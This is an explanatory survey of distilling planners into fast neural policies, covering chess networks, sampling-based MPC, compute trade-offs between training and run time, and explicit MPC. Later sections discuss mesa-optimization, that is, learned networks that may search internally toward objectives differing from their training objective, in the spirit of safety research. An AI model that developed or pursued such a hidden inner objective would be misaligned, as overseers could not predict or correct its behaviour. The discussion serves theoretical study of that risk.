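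The network in *Chessformer* (2026) chooses its move in a single evaluation, without explicitly comparing candidates. It has 191 million weights and was trained on the output of Leela Chess Zero's search. Its developers also used the network within the full Leela program, which then won several elite computer tournaments that included Stockfish. Better distillation has therefore strengthened both the network and the system that searches, without making search redundant.

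### The difference between copying a search and playing without one

Miłosz and colleagues started from a Chessformer network that Leela's developers released, and asked whether copying a search is the right way to train a player that will not search. They identified two mismatches.

The search's visit counts, which are the policy's training target, favour moves that are good for a player who can search again on the next turn. Suppose one move wins if the player finds the five correct moves that follow and loses otherwise, while another wins 60 per cent of the time with ordinary play. A search that sees the whole line should choose the first move, but a network that finds each of the five moves with probability 0.8 would win only 33 per cent of the time that way, so it should choose the second.

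The second mismatch is in the positions. The training games came from players that used search, but the network playing alone makes different mistakes and reaches different positions. DAgger addresses this problem.

Reinforcement learning from the network's own games avoids both mismatches. It rewards moves by how well they work for a player without search, in positions such a player reaches. Miłosz and colleagues trained the network this way for 2,000 steps, with a KL penalty that kept it from abandoning the moves Leela's search had favoured. Accuracy on 100,000 tactical puzzles rose from 93.9 to 94.9 per cent. The highest-rated version gained 16.6 points (give or take about 8) over the original network's rating of 2,374, and scored 52 per cent against it over 1,000 games. Even this gain is probably a slight overestimate, because it is the largest from many configurations.

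Correcting the two mismatches recovered very little of what a search adds. Two thousand steps is a short training run, and a longer one might recover more. But the result fits the view that most of the gap in chess comes from limits on what this network can compute in one evaluation, and only a small part from its training targets.

Forced mates show where a single evaluation falls short. In a mate in five, the attacker has to find five winning moves in a row against any defence. The original network solved the following shares of positions, choosing its most probable move every time:

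| Moves to mate | Solved by the network alone | Estimated accuracy on the first move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 98.8% | 98.9% |
| 3 | 92.6% | 93.7% |
| 4 | 77.2% | 83.3% |
| 5 | 58.0% | 75.2% |

The last column gives a rough estimate of how often the network finds the first move. It is each success rate divided by the one above it, because a player who finds the first move of a mate in five then faces a mate in four. The estimate is rough because the positions differ from row to row. If the network erred on each move only as often as it does in mates in one, it would solve 99.7 per cent of mates in five. Instead, the first move gets harder to find as the mate gets further away. The additional training raised the success rate on mates in four to about 81 per cent.

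However, training on puzzles can weaken a network's overall play. Miłosz and colleagues trained another copy of the network directly on puzzle solutions. It reached 96.8 per cent on the puzzles, the best result in the study, but lost 258 Elo points and scored only about 22 per cent against the original. The puzzles didn't come from the network's own games, so training on them improved its choices in those positions but damaged its play elsewhere.

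These comparisons also depend on how the network picks a move from its distribution. Without any look-ahead, the original network was 361 Elo points stronger when it sampled from a sharpened version of its distribution than when it sampled moves in proportion to their probabilities. In both MuZero studies, the network sampled its actions when it played alone, and a search usually returns a sharper distribution than the one it starts from. Some of the benefit attributed to planning in those studies may therefore come from choosing the most probable action more often.

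### A network that proposes and a planner that chooses

The chess network's mistakes suggest that a planner may not need a full search to correct them. In the 100,000 puzzles, the network chose a wrong move in 6,840 positions. The right move was its second choice in 71 per cent of those positions and among its top five in 97 per cent. A planner could examine only those five moves, but it would still have to recognize the right one, which for a long mate means looking several moves ahead.

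In some robotics systems, a network proposes plans and a small planner checks and refines them. In Step-MPPI, the method in *Toward Single-Step MPPI via Differentiable Predictive Control*, the network proposes the mean and spread of the next command for a single step of MPPI. Training adjusts the network, the temperature and the weights of the one-step cost together, so that the short planner minimizes the cost over a long horizon.

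For a simulated racing car, Step-MPPI uses 1,024 one-step samples, while the comparison MPPI controller uses 16,384 samples of 40 steps. For a simulated four-legged robot, Step-MPPI uses 512 one-step samples and MPPI uses 16,384 samples of 20 steps. In 100 test runs with the robot, Step-MPPI succeeded every time, a network trained on the same cost function and used without sampling succeeded in 95, and MPPI succeeded in 83 or 84 (the paper gives both figures). Each decision took 4.3 milliseconds with Step-MPPI, 3.8 with the network alone and 15.1 with MPPI.

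The difference was much larger in a simulated city where the controller limits the flow of traffic between districts. Training started with about 4,000 vehicles on each of the busiest routes. In tests with similar traffic, the network alone left 133 vehicles in the city at the end, Step-MPPI left 157, and ordinary MPPI left more than 10,000. Step-MPPI did better than the network on the total time that vehicles spent in the city. With about 5,000 vehicles on each of the busiest routes, the network alone left 9,782 and Step-MPPI left 687, so one step of sampling corrected most of the network's errors in unfamiliar traffic.

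This comparison differs from the MuZero one because the network that acts alone and the network inside Step-MPPI were trained separately, and neither is a copy of a planner. The results show what a small planner adds to a system designed around it, but they don't measure an amortization gap.

In *Generative Models From and For Sampling-Based MPC*, Brudermüller, Hung and colleagues (2025) trained a flow-matching network to propose whole plans. They ran CEM in simulation without a time limit and used the plans from successful runs as training data. At run time, the controller simulates 32 plans per decision, half from CEM's Gaussian distribution and half from the network, and executes the best one. They compared it with CEM alone, also at 32 plans per decision, and with a controller that draws all 32 plans from the network. The table gives success rates in simulation.

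| Task | CEM alone | Best of the network's plans | CEM and network together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push a T-shaped block into place | 85% | 99% | 99.8% |
| The same, planning 1 second ahead instead of 3 | 78% | 84% | 96% |
| Push a K-shaped block, with the network trained on the T | 55% | 89% | 96% |
| Push a chair around an obstacle with a four-legged robot | 33% | 18% | 83% |
| The same, with a penalty for hitting the obstacle | 27% | 3% | 56% |

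All three controllers do some planning at run time. Even the one in the middle column simulates 32 of the network's plans and picks the best, which is enough on the T-shaped block. On the chair task, the network's plans and those from CEM's Gaussian work well together, but neither does well alone. The chair gets stuck on an obstacle if it is pushed straight towards its target. The network proposes ways around the obstacle, and the Gaussian refines the current plan. The executed plan came from the Gaussian 69 per cent of the time, but the network's proposals still mattered greatly, because the Gaussian did not do well without them.

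On the real robot, with the penalty for hitting the obstacle, the combination succeeded in 12 of 20 attempts and CEM alone in 1 of 10. Brudermüller and colleagues stopped the CEM trials early because repeated collisions were damaging the robot.

Brudermüller and colleagues got good results from training once on a sampling planner's plans, though Kurtz and Burdick had found that this works poorly. When Brudermüller's group tried repeated rounds of planning and training on the T-shaped block, the success rate fell. They think the network lost some of the variety in its plans and began to propose the same ones as CEM. Their single round probably worked because the planner could use more samples and a longer horizon offline than in real time, and because they discarded the failed runs.

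### What kind of task leaves a large gap

Much of the difference between tasks depends on how much harm a single wrong action does, which is the quantity u in the DAgger bound. A running robot that applies slightly the wrong torque can correct it a fraction of a second later, so a close copy of the planner performs about as well as the planner. In Go or chess, one wrong move can lose the game, and the opponent will try to exploit it. A network that avoids a losing move in 99 per cent of positions will avoid one for 40 moves in only 67 per cent of games. Search catches many of these errors by checking what follows each move. Acrobot is a physical task, but the gap between policy and planner is still large, possibly because balancing upright is unstable and small errors quickly bring the pendulum down.

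A network that is nearly perfect in familiar conditions can still perform worse in unfamiliar ones, as with the heavier traffic. A planner can make up the difference if its model and cost function still apply. The traffic controller had the equations for the flow of vehicles, and the controller that pushed the K-shaped block could simulate that block. In a new maze, MuZero gained little even with a perfect simulator, because its search still depended on a value estimate learned in other mazes. A new requirement, such as avoiding the obstacle in the chair task, can also make the network perform worse, because its plans still don't account for that requirement.

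Some gaps between planner and policy come from the training method and would shrink with a better one. TD-MPC2's gap on the dog and humanoid tasks was large until Wang and colleagues trained the network differently, so one measurement on one system is weak evidence of whether a task needs planning at run time.

A planner can also perform worse than the policy distilled from it. A real-time planner has to finish before the next command is due, and a slow one acts on old information. This may partly explain why the diffusion student of Marquez Julbe and colleagues outperformed its MPC teacher on the real robot arm. Experiments that pause the simulation while the planner computes leave out the effect of this delay.

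## Dividing optimization between training and run time

The performance gap between a planner and its distilled policy is large in Go and almost absent for a simulated running dog, so no single split between training and run time suits every task. Two calculations help choose the split for a given task. One counts bits of optimization, which depends on how many different situations the system has to handle, and the other counts compute, which depends on how many decisions it will make.

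### A toy model of the split

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, consider an environment with N instances, each of which needs a completely different policy. Their model has three other quantities:

- P is the number of bits of optimization that the learning algorithm applies in training, roughly in proportion to the number of training steps.
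- x is the number of bits that the trained network applies by itself at run time, in whichever instance it faces.
- f(x) is the number of training bits it takes to produce a network that can do this.

The learning algorithm uses the remaining P − f(x) bits to tune the network's behaviour, and it has to spread them over all N instances. The x bits at run time all go to the instance at hand. Each instance therefore receives

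B(x) = (P − f(x))/N + x

bits. Hubinger and colleagues assume that training settles on the x that makes B largest, subject to f(x) being no greater than P.

The slope of B is 1 − f′(x)/N, so an optimum between the two extremes satisfies

f′(x) = N.

One more bit of optimization at run time replaces f′(x) bits of training, which would have given each instance f′(x)/N bits. The exchange is worth making while f′(x) is less than N. The point where f′(x) = N is a maximum if each further run-time bit replaces more training than the last. For example, let P = 10,000, N = 100 and f(x) = x², so that f′(x) = 2x. The best x is then 50, which replaces 2,500 bits of training. The remaining 7,500 bits give each instance 75 bits, for a total of 125 bits per instance. Putting all the optimization in training, or all of it at run time, gives 100 bits per instance.

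If every run-time bit costs the same, there is no optimum in between. With f(x) = 100x, B changes by 1 − 100/N for each run-time bit, so the best choice is always one extreme or the other:

| Number of instances N | Bits per instance, all in training | Bits per instance, all at run time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 100 |

The switch to run-time optimization comes at N = 100, the number of training bits needed to produce one run-time bit. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that diverse environments favour run-time optimization, and they compare plants with animals to illustrate this. Evolution had to tune plants' responses for a very wide range of conditions, which kept those responses simple, while an animal with a nervous system can work out a response to its current situation.

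### Shared structure and the effective N

The assumption that matters most is that instances have nothing in common. A network that generalises uses what it learned in one instance in others. Suppose a fraction s of the tuning bits helps in every instance and the rest helps in only one. Each instance then receives a share s + (1 − s)/N of those bits instead of 1/N, just as if the number of instances were

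N_eff = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N).

With N = 1,000 and s = 0.02, N_eff is about 48. That is below the switch at 100, so all the optimization should again go into training, where it gives each instance 210 bits. N_eff can't exceed 1/s, which is 50 here. In this example, sharing just over 1 per cent of the tuning bits is enough to keep N_eff below 100, and the optimization in training, for any N.

Hubinger and colleagues also published the argument on a forum as *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, and a reader there made a similar objection. Developers pretrain a language model on a broad range of text because this becomes more useful as the model is given more tasks. GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, handles many tasks with the same policy of predicting the next word, so adding tasks favours more training.

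Another reader described a game whose rounds share almost no structure. In the one-player version, the player starts with a random string and adds either A or B to the end. The game then replaces the string with its SHA-256 hash, a scrambled 256-bit number. After ten turns, the player wins if the first bit is 1. A player who can compute the hashes in advance needs to try only about two sequences on average to find a win. Practice with one starting string seems useless for the next, so a player relying on learned rules of thumb should win only about half the time. Most tasks that engineers care about lie between this game and next-word prediction.

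### Can the bits be added?

The formula treats training bits and run-time bits as interchangeable, and in a simple case they are. If training has narrowed a network's proposals to the best 1 in 1,024 of all possible actions (10 bits), and a planner picks the best of 1,024 proposals, the result is in roughly the best 1 in a million (20 bits). But if the network already puts nearly all its probability on the best action, a planner gains little by choosing among its proposals. In the earlier example with two plans, a sixth round of weighting at run time added only 0.03 bits.

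Training can also make run-time optimization more effective. *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (2026) analyses a solvable linear model in which a fixed budget is split between training samples and repeated tries at run time. More training makes the error fall faster as the number of tries grows, until this effect levels off. The best split therefore puts more into training than it would if training did not change how fast the error falls.

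It is unclear how to count the training bits. A forum reader asked how many times gradient descent halves its search space. One suggested answer is to take the share of all possible weight settings that score at least as well as the final one, and count the halvings needed to reach that share. This measures selection among networks, while run-time bits measure selection among actions, so the two kinds of bits are not necessarily equivalent.

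The model also needs a limit on x, as Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge, because computing power is finite. In the table, the case with 1,000 instances requires 100 bits at run time. To supply them by choosing the best of n random samples, a planner would need 2¹⁰⁰ samples, or about 10³⁰. The racing car's planner, with 1,200 candidates, supplies about 10 bits. If x can't exceed 10, the best split with 1,000 instances gives 19 bits, nine of them from tuning in training. Planners can do better when they get feedback on parts of a plan. If a plan consists of 100 independent choices between two options, and the planner can score each choice separately, it needs only 200 evaluations to get all 100 bits. Tree search and CEM both exploit this kind of structure, to the extent that the task has it.

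Finally, the model assumes that f is the same in every environment, since search is a general method. A forum reader called this false, because a good search needs built-in knowledge of the domain to avoid redoing work that training has already done. The difficulty of searching also depends on the problem's structure. For example, finding values that make a logical formula true is hard in general, but easy if each clause contains at most two variables. A reply from Hubinger and colleagues' side conceded that f varies, but said the model needs only that environments differ more in how much optimization they require than in how hard that optimization is to produce.

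When an engineer writes the planner, as with MPPI or MCTS, training doesn't have to produce it, so f(x) is close to zero. In the toy model, it is then best to do as much run-time optimization as compute allows.

### When a policy repays its training

A distilled policy saves compute only if it makes enough decisions to repay the cost of the teacher's labels and of fitting the network. Its total cost equals the planner's after

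n = (label cost + fitting cost) / (planner cost per decision − network cost per decision)

decisions. Suppose the planner takes 20 milliseconds per decision, the engineer collects one million labels at the same 20 milliseconds each, fitting takes two hours, and the network takes 0.2 milliseconds per decision. The labels cost 20,000 seconds and the fitting 7,200. Each decision by the network saves 19.8 milliseconds, so the policy breaks even after about 1.4 million decisions. At 50 decisions a second, that is 7.6 hours of operation. If 100 robots use the same network, they each need less than five minutes.

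If each label takes as much computation as planning one decision at run time, the policy must make more decisions than there were labels to break even. Marquez Julbe and colleagues stored 55.5 million plans for their robot arm, so at 250 decisions a second it would have to run for at least 62 hours to break even, if each plan took as much computation offline as it would on the arm.

The calculation assumes that the student performs as well as the planner, and it counts a second of computation in a data centre the same as a second on the robot, where power and weight are limited. It also ignores control deadlines and changing goals. If the planner can't meet the control deadline, its lower total computation is irrelevant. If a new goal requires new labels, the policy has to reach the break-even point again before the goal next changes.

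A large number of decisions n favours training, because one network serves every decision, while a large number of instances N favours run-time optimization, because training has to be divided among the instances. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) considers a fixed total compute budget, equal to training compute plus n times the compute per query. At the best split, a unit of compute added to every query has to improve accuracy n times as much as a unit added to training, because it uses n times as much of the budget. In the toy model, a bit at run time is worth N bits of tuning. If every decision were a new instance with nothing in common with the others, the two effects would cancel.

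### Exchange rates in Hex and other tasks

The break-even formula compares two fixed systems, but engineers can often vary training and search continuously. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured the trade-off between them in Hex. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks of different sizes on boards from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9, with each search during training examining 64 positions. He then varied the run-time search of the networks trained on the 9 by 9 board from 1 position to 512. For each tenfold increase in training compute, a system could reach the same Elo rating with about one-fifteenth as much compute at run time, until the search was down to a single position.

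Jones had expected run-time compute to be much cheaper than training compute, and was surprised that the two could be traded so evenly. His explanation is that run-time optimization only has to find a good move in one position, while training has to improve play over the whole distribution of positions. He found that an agent with twice its opponent's training compute won about two thirds of the games. The same win rate results if each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute and the highest number wins. Doubling the number of draws adds one bit of optimization, so training compute behaved like sampling in this respect. Jones treats the match as a coincidence until someone finds it in other games.

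*Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023), a survey for the research organisation Epoch AI, repeated and extended the Hex analysis. For weak agents, about 40 times more run-time compute replaced 10 times more training compute. For strong agents, 40 times more training compute replaced about 13 times more run-time compute, and at perfect play the trade-off disappeared. Without more search, larger networks could not get beyond about 500 Elo points below perfect play.

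The survey also estimates how far other techniques can shift compute between training and run time while keeping performance constant:

| Technique | Largest change in training compute | Largest change in run-time compute |
|---|---|---|
| Train a smaller language model on more data | 16-fold | 5-fold |
| Vary the size of the tree search | 40-fold | 40-fold |
| Remove unimportant weights and retrain | about 10-fold | about 10-fold |
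| Sample many answers, expensive to check | 10-fold | 28-fold |
| Sample many answers, cheap to check | 1,000-fold | 1,000,000-fold |

The last row stands out because a program can test thousands of candidate solutions automatically, as when code must pass a set of tests. Villalobos and Atkinson have little confidence in this row because they extrapolated over twice the range of their data, and because extra samples eventually stopped helping on an easier set of mathematics problems.

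These rates imply a split that minimizes total compute. Suppose that multiplying training compute T by 10^β allows total run-time compute I to fall by a factor of 10^α. At the minimum, a small shift in either direction leaves T + I unchanged, so βT = αI. Training should then take a share α/(α + β) of the total, as Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* derives. Jones's rate gives α = 1.18 for β = 1, so training should take 54 per cent. The Hex figures from Villalobos and Atkinson give 62 per cent for weak agents and 41 per cent for strong ones.

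The shares do not depend on the number of decisions, but the compute per decision does. If α and β are equal and the number of decisions grows tenfold, training with about 3.2 times more compute and searching with about 3.2 times less per decision keeps performance the same with the least total compute. This works only while there is search left to remove. Once a policy acts with a single network evaluation, each further decision adds to the run-time compute, although a smaller network could still reduce it.

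### Newer estimates from language models

Language models have made these rates more important, because many now generate long chains of reasoning before they answer. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, compared models by training compute and by the number of tokens (pieces of text) they used at run time. To score 70 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, models trained with about 10²⁵ operations needed 111,300 tokens, and those trained with about 10²⁴ needed 1.6 million. He describes the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, which would be a factor of 25, but his token counts give a factor of about 14, close to Jones's figure for Hex. The difference in compute is probably smaller than that, because each token from a larger model usually takes more compute.

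This comparison is rough because it averages the best models in each group, and those models differ in more than training compute. The trade is also limited, because in every release period that Ruiloba Portilla examined, scores levelled off as token use grew, and models with more training compute scored higher at any token budget. The rate also varied between tasks. He compared two OpenAI models released together, one trained with nine times the compute of the other. The larger model gained about five times as much per extra token on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, but the smaller model gained more on a test of conversational agents.

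A developer who knows in advance how much search will happen at run time can train a different model suited to it. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) fixed the budgets for training and run time, then varied model size, the amount of training data and the number of answers sampled. For the same compute, a smaller model can train on more text and make more attempts. The paper counted a question as solved if any attempt was correct.

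The standard recipe for training language models, called Chinchilla after a DeepMind model, uses about 20 tokens of text per weight. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the best model under this recipe had 455 million weights. It could make about two attempts within the run-time budget and solved 27.3 per cent of the questions. A model with 37 million weights, trained on about 3,000 tokens per weight, could make 27 attempts and solved 49.9 per cent. The smaller models scored higher on all eight tasks that Roberts and colleagues tested, although scores on several were below 10 per cent for every model. All of the models had fewer than a billion weights. The method also needs a way to recognise a correct answer among the attempts.

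The training objective can change as well. *Compute Aligned Training* (2026) derives a formula for the number of attempts at which a model trained for many attempts overtakes one trained for fewer. The first crossover came at two attempts in its experiments, as predicted. In chess, too, which model was better depended on whether the player would search. Extra candidates at run time are worth more than extra training samples in the solvable model of *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) only if the system scores the candidates well and the task is easy enough.

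### More compute and unfamiliar situations

Millidge argues that extra compute affects direct and amortized optimizers differently. A direct optimizer can use it to search further, so its behaviour can end up arbitrarily far from anything it has done before. An amortized optimizer uses it to fit the training data more closely, and Millidge expects this improvement to follow the power laws measured in language models, with sharply diminishing returns. Direct optimizers also need little data. A chess program that uses MCTS needs only the rules and enough compute, while a network that plays without search has to train on millions of games.

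He draws a similar contrast for situations far from the training data. There, an amortized optimizer depends entirely on how well its network generalises, and he doubts that neural networks can generalise arbitrarily far. The optimizer's behaviour should therefore stay close to the data, and developers might be able to characterise it before deployment. He thinks this probably makes such systems safer, provided that the data make dangerous behaviour improbable. He is uncertain which kind of optimizer will dominate advanced AI, but expects hybrids that are mainly amortized.

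The measurements in the previous section only partly support this. Planning corrected most of the traffic network's errors in heavier traffic but helped MuZero little in new mazes. Millidge acknowledges, in reply to a reader, that small errors in a model grow quickly as a plan gets longer. Extra compute can therefore move a direct optimizer far from its past behaviour without improving its results.

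One reader questioned whether developers can predict how an amortized system will behave far from its data. Scaling laws describe how error falls on data similar to the training data. Nobody can list every unfamiliar situation a system might meet, so these laws are little help in predicting how much it will misgeneralise in any one of them.

Another reader objected that the contrast depends on how developers use the compute. In reinforcement learning, they can use it to collect more experience instead of fitting a fixed data set more closely. More compute then changes both the data set and the behaviour the network learns to reproduce. Expert iteration works this way, which weakens Millidge's claim that extra compute keeps an amortized system close to its original data.

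In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Ord (2025) makes a related distinction for language models between using run-time compute to improve answers for customers and using it in a developer's training programme. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on a standard set of benchmarks is falling by a median factor of 73 a year. This makes it much cheaper to generate reasoning for the next model to train on, although we can't tell from his data how much developers already do this.

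The reader's objection also applies to safety. Unless its exploration avoids harmful outcomes, an agent that gathers enough experience will reach them as well as useful ones. Developers would then have to find and remove the harmful behaviour from the data, which might be as hard as preventing a planner from choosing it.

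## What it would mean for a policy to contain a search

The toy model of training and run time assumes that a trained network can apply x bits of optimization by itself. Whether a distilled policy does so depends on what counts as optimization inside a network, and it is easy to confuse three claims:

- A search produced the policy. This holds for every distilled policy.
- The policy behaves as if it searched. Its actions match those of a planner, at least in the situations that anyone has checked.
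- The policy searches. While it runs, its own computation generates options, scores them and chooses by score.

Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a bottle cap. It holds water well because a person searched through possible designs, but the cap doesn't search. It is harder to judge whether a chess network does. The original network that Miłosz and colleagues tested solves nearly every mate in one, as a one-move search would. It could be trying each move internally or recognising the pattern of pieces, and its score would be the same either way.

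### A search and a represented objective

Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through a space of possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective function represented explicitly inside it. They call a trained model that does this a mesa-optimizer, and the learning algorithm that produced it the base optimizer. The base objective is the criterion the learning algorithm uses to choose among models, and the mesa-objective is the criterion the trained model uses to choose among its own options. In a 2026 conference talk, Tucker, Gleave and Garriga-Alonso similarly define search as an algorithm that considers many plans and picks the best by some evaluation criterion.

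The definition concerns the algorithm a system runs, so we can't tell from behaviour alone whether a system meets it. Hubinger and colleagues use the term "behavioural objective" for the goal an observer would infer by asking which reward function makes the observed actions optimal. Every system has one, even a bottle cap. The cap's might award 1 for doing exactly what the cap does and 0 for anything else, but the observer would learn nothing new from it.

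Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that there is no general and precise definition of an optimizer. The forum post *Searching for Search* says their definition has the advantage that some processes, such as Monte Carlo tree search, clearly qualify. But it adds that the space of search algorithms seems much larger than the usual examples suggest, and that nobody knows which of them a neural network is likely to learn.

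### Mesa-search and mesa-control

Demski considers the definition too narrow because it excludes everything that *Selection vs Control* classifies as control. For example, a guided missile may use a simple model to track its target and a formula to steer towards it. It represents a goal and pursues it effectively without comparing alternative courses. Demski therefore distinguishes mesa-searchers, trained models that search internally, from mesa-controllers, trained models that steer towards an outcome without searching. A method that reliably prevented mesa-search could still leave mesa-controllers that steer towards the wrong outcome. He thinks mesa-searchers are probably the greater concern, because they could model the world explicitly, including the training process, and make elaborate plans.

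Some networks don't fit neatly into either group. Demski discusses reinforcement learning agents that keep improving after their weights are frozen, because their internal memory changes with experience. Such an agent may have acquired its own learning algorithm, or merely a good predictive model. If rainy days tend to follow rainy days, a forecaster whose model includes this pattern will raise its estimate of rain after each wet day, and will appear to learn. Similarly, a distilled policy with memory could adapt to a heavier load by recognising the load from recent motion, without comparing any plans.

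A commenter on the forum post *matt botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning* doubts that the distinction between mesa-search and mesa-control means much, since many problems can be solved exactly.

Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher, distinguishes internal optimization, a search inside the system, from external optimization, a reliable tendency to push the surroundings towards a small set of states, however the system does it. Shimi treated internal optimization as a special case of external optimization, but a reader objected that a search can succeed in its model and achieve nothing in the world. In *Goal-Directedness and Behavior, Redux*, Shimi argues that the range of possible behaviours is what matters for safety, and that even a definition based purely on internal structure would limit how a system can behave.

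*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* uses finite automata, simple machines that read a string of symbols and accept or reject it, to illustrate the difference between how a system behaves and how it is built. A non-deterministic automaton can follow several transitions at once, while a deterministic one is always in a single state. Any non-deterministic automaton has a deterministic equivalent that accepts exactly the same strings but is built differently, and may need up to 2ⁿ states to replace n. A policy could likewise match the behavior of the planner it copies while being built differently.

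### Explicit MPC

There is a class of MPC problems in which an engineer can remove the search completely without changing a single action. The system has to be linear, so that the next state is Ax + Bu, with a quadratic cost and linear constraints on states and commands. Karg and Lucia (2018), in *Efficient Representation and Approximation of Model Predictive Control Laws via Deep Learning*, write the planning problem for the current state x and the whole sequence of commands U as

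minimize UᵀFU + xᵀGU, subject to CU ≤ Tx + c,

where the matrices F, G, C and T and the vector c follow from the model, the cost and the constraints. (We leave out a term that doesn't depend on U.) At the optimum, some constraints are exactly at their limits and the others have room to spare. If we know which ones are at their limits, the optimal U follows from a set of linear equations, so it is a matrix times x plus a constant. The same constraints stay at their limits throughout a region of states with flat boundaries. The optimal control law is therefore piecewise affine, with a separate rule u = Kx + g in each region. In explicit MPC, engineers compute all the regions and rules in advance and store them.

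For example, suppose that x is a position, the command u moves it to x + u, and u must lie between −1 and 1. With a horizon of one step and a cost of (x + u)² + u², the best command is −x/2 for x between −2 and 2. Above 2 it is −1, and below −2 it is 1. A neural network can reproduce this law exactly with two rectified linear units (ReLUs), which return their input when it is positive and zero otherwise:

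u = 1 − ½ max(0, x + 2) + ½ max(0, x − 2).

This network matches the planner in every state, although it contains no cost function and no candidate commands.

Karg and Lucia prove that ReLU networks can represent any explicit MPC law exactly, given suitable scaling of the inputs and outputs. They write each command as the difference of two convex piecewise affine functions. Each convex function is the maximum of several affine functions. A network can compute this maximum with one layer per affine function and one more unit per layer than the state has dimensions.

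The number of regions limits how far engineers can take this. In the two-step example, each command can be at its lower limit, at its upper limit or in between, which gives nine combinations, of which five occur. With N steps there are up to 3ᴺ combinations, or 59,049 for ten steps and about 3.5 billion for twenty. Many of these never occur, and neighbouring regions may share the same first command. In the two-step case, for instance, three rules are enough to cover the five regions. But in the worst case the number of regions grows exponentially with the horizon and the number of constraints.

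A controller that uses the stored table has to find the region that contains the current state. It can do this with a binary tree that checks at each branch which side of a boundary the state is on. A balanced tree needs about 20 checks for a million regions, but building the tree can take too long for larger problems. A ReLU network needs no separate lookup, since the signs of its units' inputs determine which affine rule applies. It can also be far more compact than a table. By a formula in *In Proximity of ReLU DNN, PWA Function, and Explicit MPC* (Fahandezh-Saadi and Tomizuka, 2020), a network with two inputs, one output and five layers of ten units can have at least 21.9 million regions with only 481 weights. The rules in those regions all depend on the same weights, so such a network can represent only a small fraction of the laws with that many regions.

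An explicit MPC controller searches, in the everyday sense, for the region that contains the current state, but it never evaluates how good a plan is. Hubinger and colleagues exclude similar cases when they note that a model that learns the output for each input separately can never be a mesa-optimizer. By their definition, explicit MPC is not an optimizer, even though it always returns the optimal action, because all the optimization happened before the controller ran.

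The converse also holds. Fahandezh-Saadi and Tomizuka cite a theorem that every continuous piecewise affine function can be computed by solving a linear program with the input as a parameter, then applying a linear map to the solution. Every ReLU network computes such a function, so we can describe any ReLU network as an optimizer, even one with random weights. In the example, let z₁ be the smallest number that is at least 1 and at least x/2, and let z₂ be the smallest number that is at least 0 and at least x/2 + 1. Then z₁ − z₂ is exactly the planner's command, but the linear program minimizes z₁ + z₂, which is unrelated to the planner's trade-off between position and effort. That a policy behaves as if it optimized something is therefore very weak evidence about what happens inside it.

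### What counts as searching

The table applies the definitions to four controllers.

| Controller | Compares candidates at run time | Represents a cost or target | Accepts a new one |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPPI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Solver for a quadratic cost without constraints | No | Yes | Yes, if quadratic |
| Explicit MPC, as a table or a network | No | No | No |
| Thermostat | No | A temperature | Another temperature |

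Writers disagree most about the solver. The forum post *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* uses "search" only for processes that evaluate a number of candidates and return the best. In the replies, its author points out that Gauss–Jordan elimination, a standard way to solve linear equations, calculates an optimal solution without trying any others. John Wentworth, another writer on alignment, defines search more broadly, as a process that takes any problem from a wide class and returns a solution. On that view, evaluating candidates one by one is an inefficient way to search, and people solving hard problems spend most of their effort on subproblems and analogies.

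The definition of search affects what a researcher should look for in a distilled policy. A network that compares candidates would have several options and their scores in its activations, while one that solves problems more generally could work on a single plan throughout. Both would need some representation of the goal, which explicit MPC lacks.

### The case for inner search after distillation

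Hubinger and colleagues describe several conditions that would favour mesa-optimization. Applied to distillation, they give an argument that copying a planner tends to produce a network with a search inside it:

1. Varied tasks reward optimization at run time, because training can't prepare a separate answer for every situation.
2. A search is a short description of a complicated policy, and training favours simple solutions.
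3. A built-in planner reduces the benefit of learning to search. Distillation removes the planner, so the benefit returns.

The toy model with N instances supports the first premise, subject to the objections about shared structure and limited computation. The premise applies better to chess than to a robot arm that always reaches for a point in the same workspace.

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the second premise with a maze. If the maze is long, listing every turn takes a lot of space, while a general method for solving mazes takes little. A learning algorithm that strongly favours short descriptions might therefore arrive at the general method even if it trains on only one maze. Chess, Go and shogi have an enormous number of positions, but a single strategy, tree search guided by heuristics, works in all of them.

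The third premise fits expert iteration less well, because the network trains to match the planner's output whether or not the planner will still run after training. An inner search that improved the match would lower the loss either way. The premise fits better when training adjusts the network and a built-in planner together, as in Step-MPPI. The sampling step then does some of the optimization, so the network gains less from doing it too. Distilling such a system into a plain network would require that network to do all of the optimization.

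Imitation might also encourage search directly. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that predicting people may involve reproducing how they optimize, and that a model could reuse that process to make its own choices. A planner's output comes from a search, so learning to predict it may have a similar effect.

None of this produces a search unless gradient descent can reach one. Gradient descent tends to make small weight changes that lower the loss immediately, and a mechanism that generates options but can't yet score them may not lower it. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a large part of an optimization algorithm may have to be in place before performance improves. A chess network might develop a search in stages, for example by first checking the opponent's immediate replies, but the argument doesn't show that such a path exists.

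### The case against

The training loss depends only on a network's outputs, so two networks that return the same actions in the training states have the same loss, whether or not they search. Explicit MPC shows that a policy can match a planner exactly without searching. This rules out the simplest argument for inner search, that a network must search because it reproduces the results of a search, but it isn't evidence against inner search either.

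Limited computation favours heuristics over search. Hubinger and colleagues expect a penalty on running time to push the learning algorithm to work out useful heuristics in advance. They conjectured that the smallest circuit that solves a problem is never a mesa-optimizer, although Hubinger has since proposed a counterexample. Distilled policies face strong pressure to run quickly, because engineers usually distil a planner to get a faster substitute.

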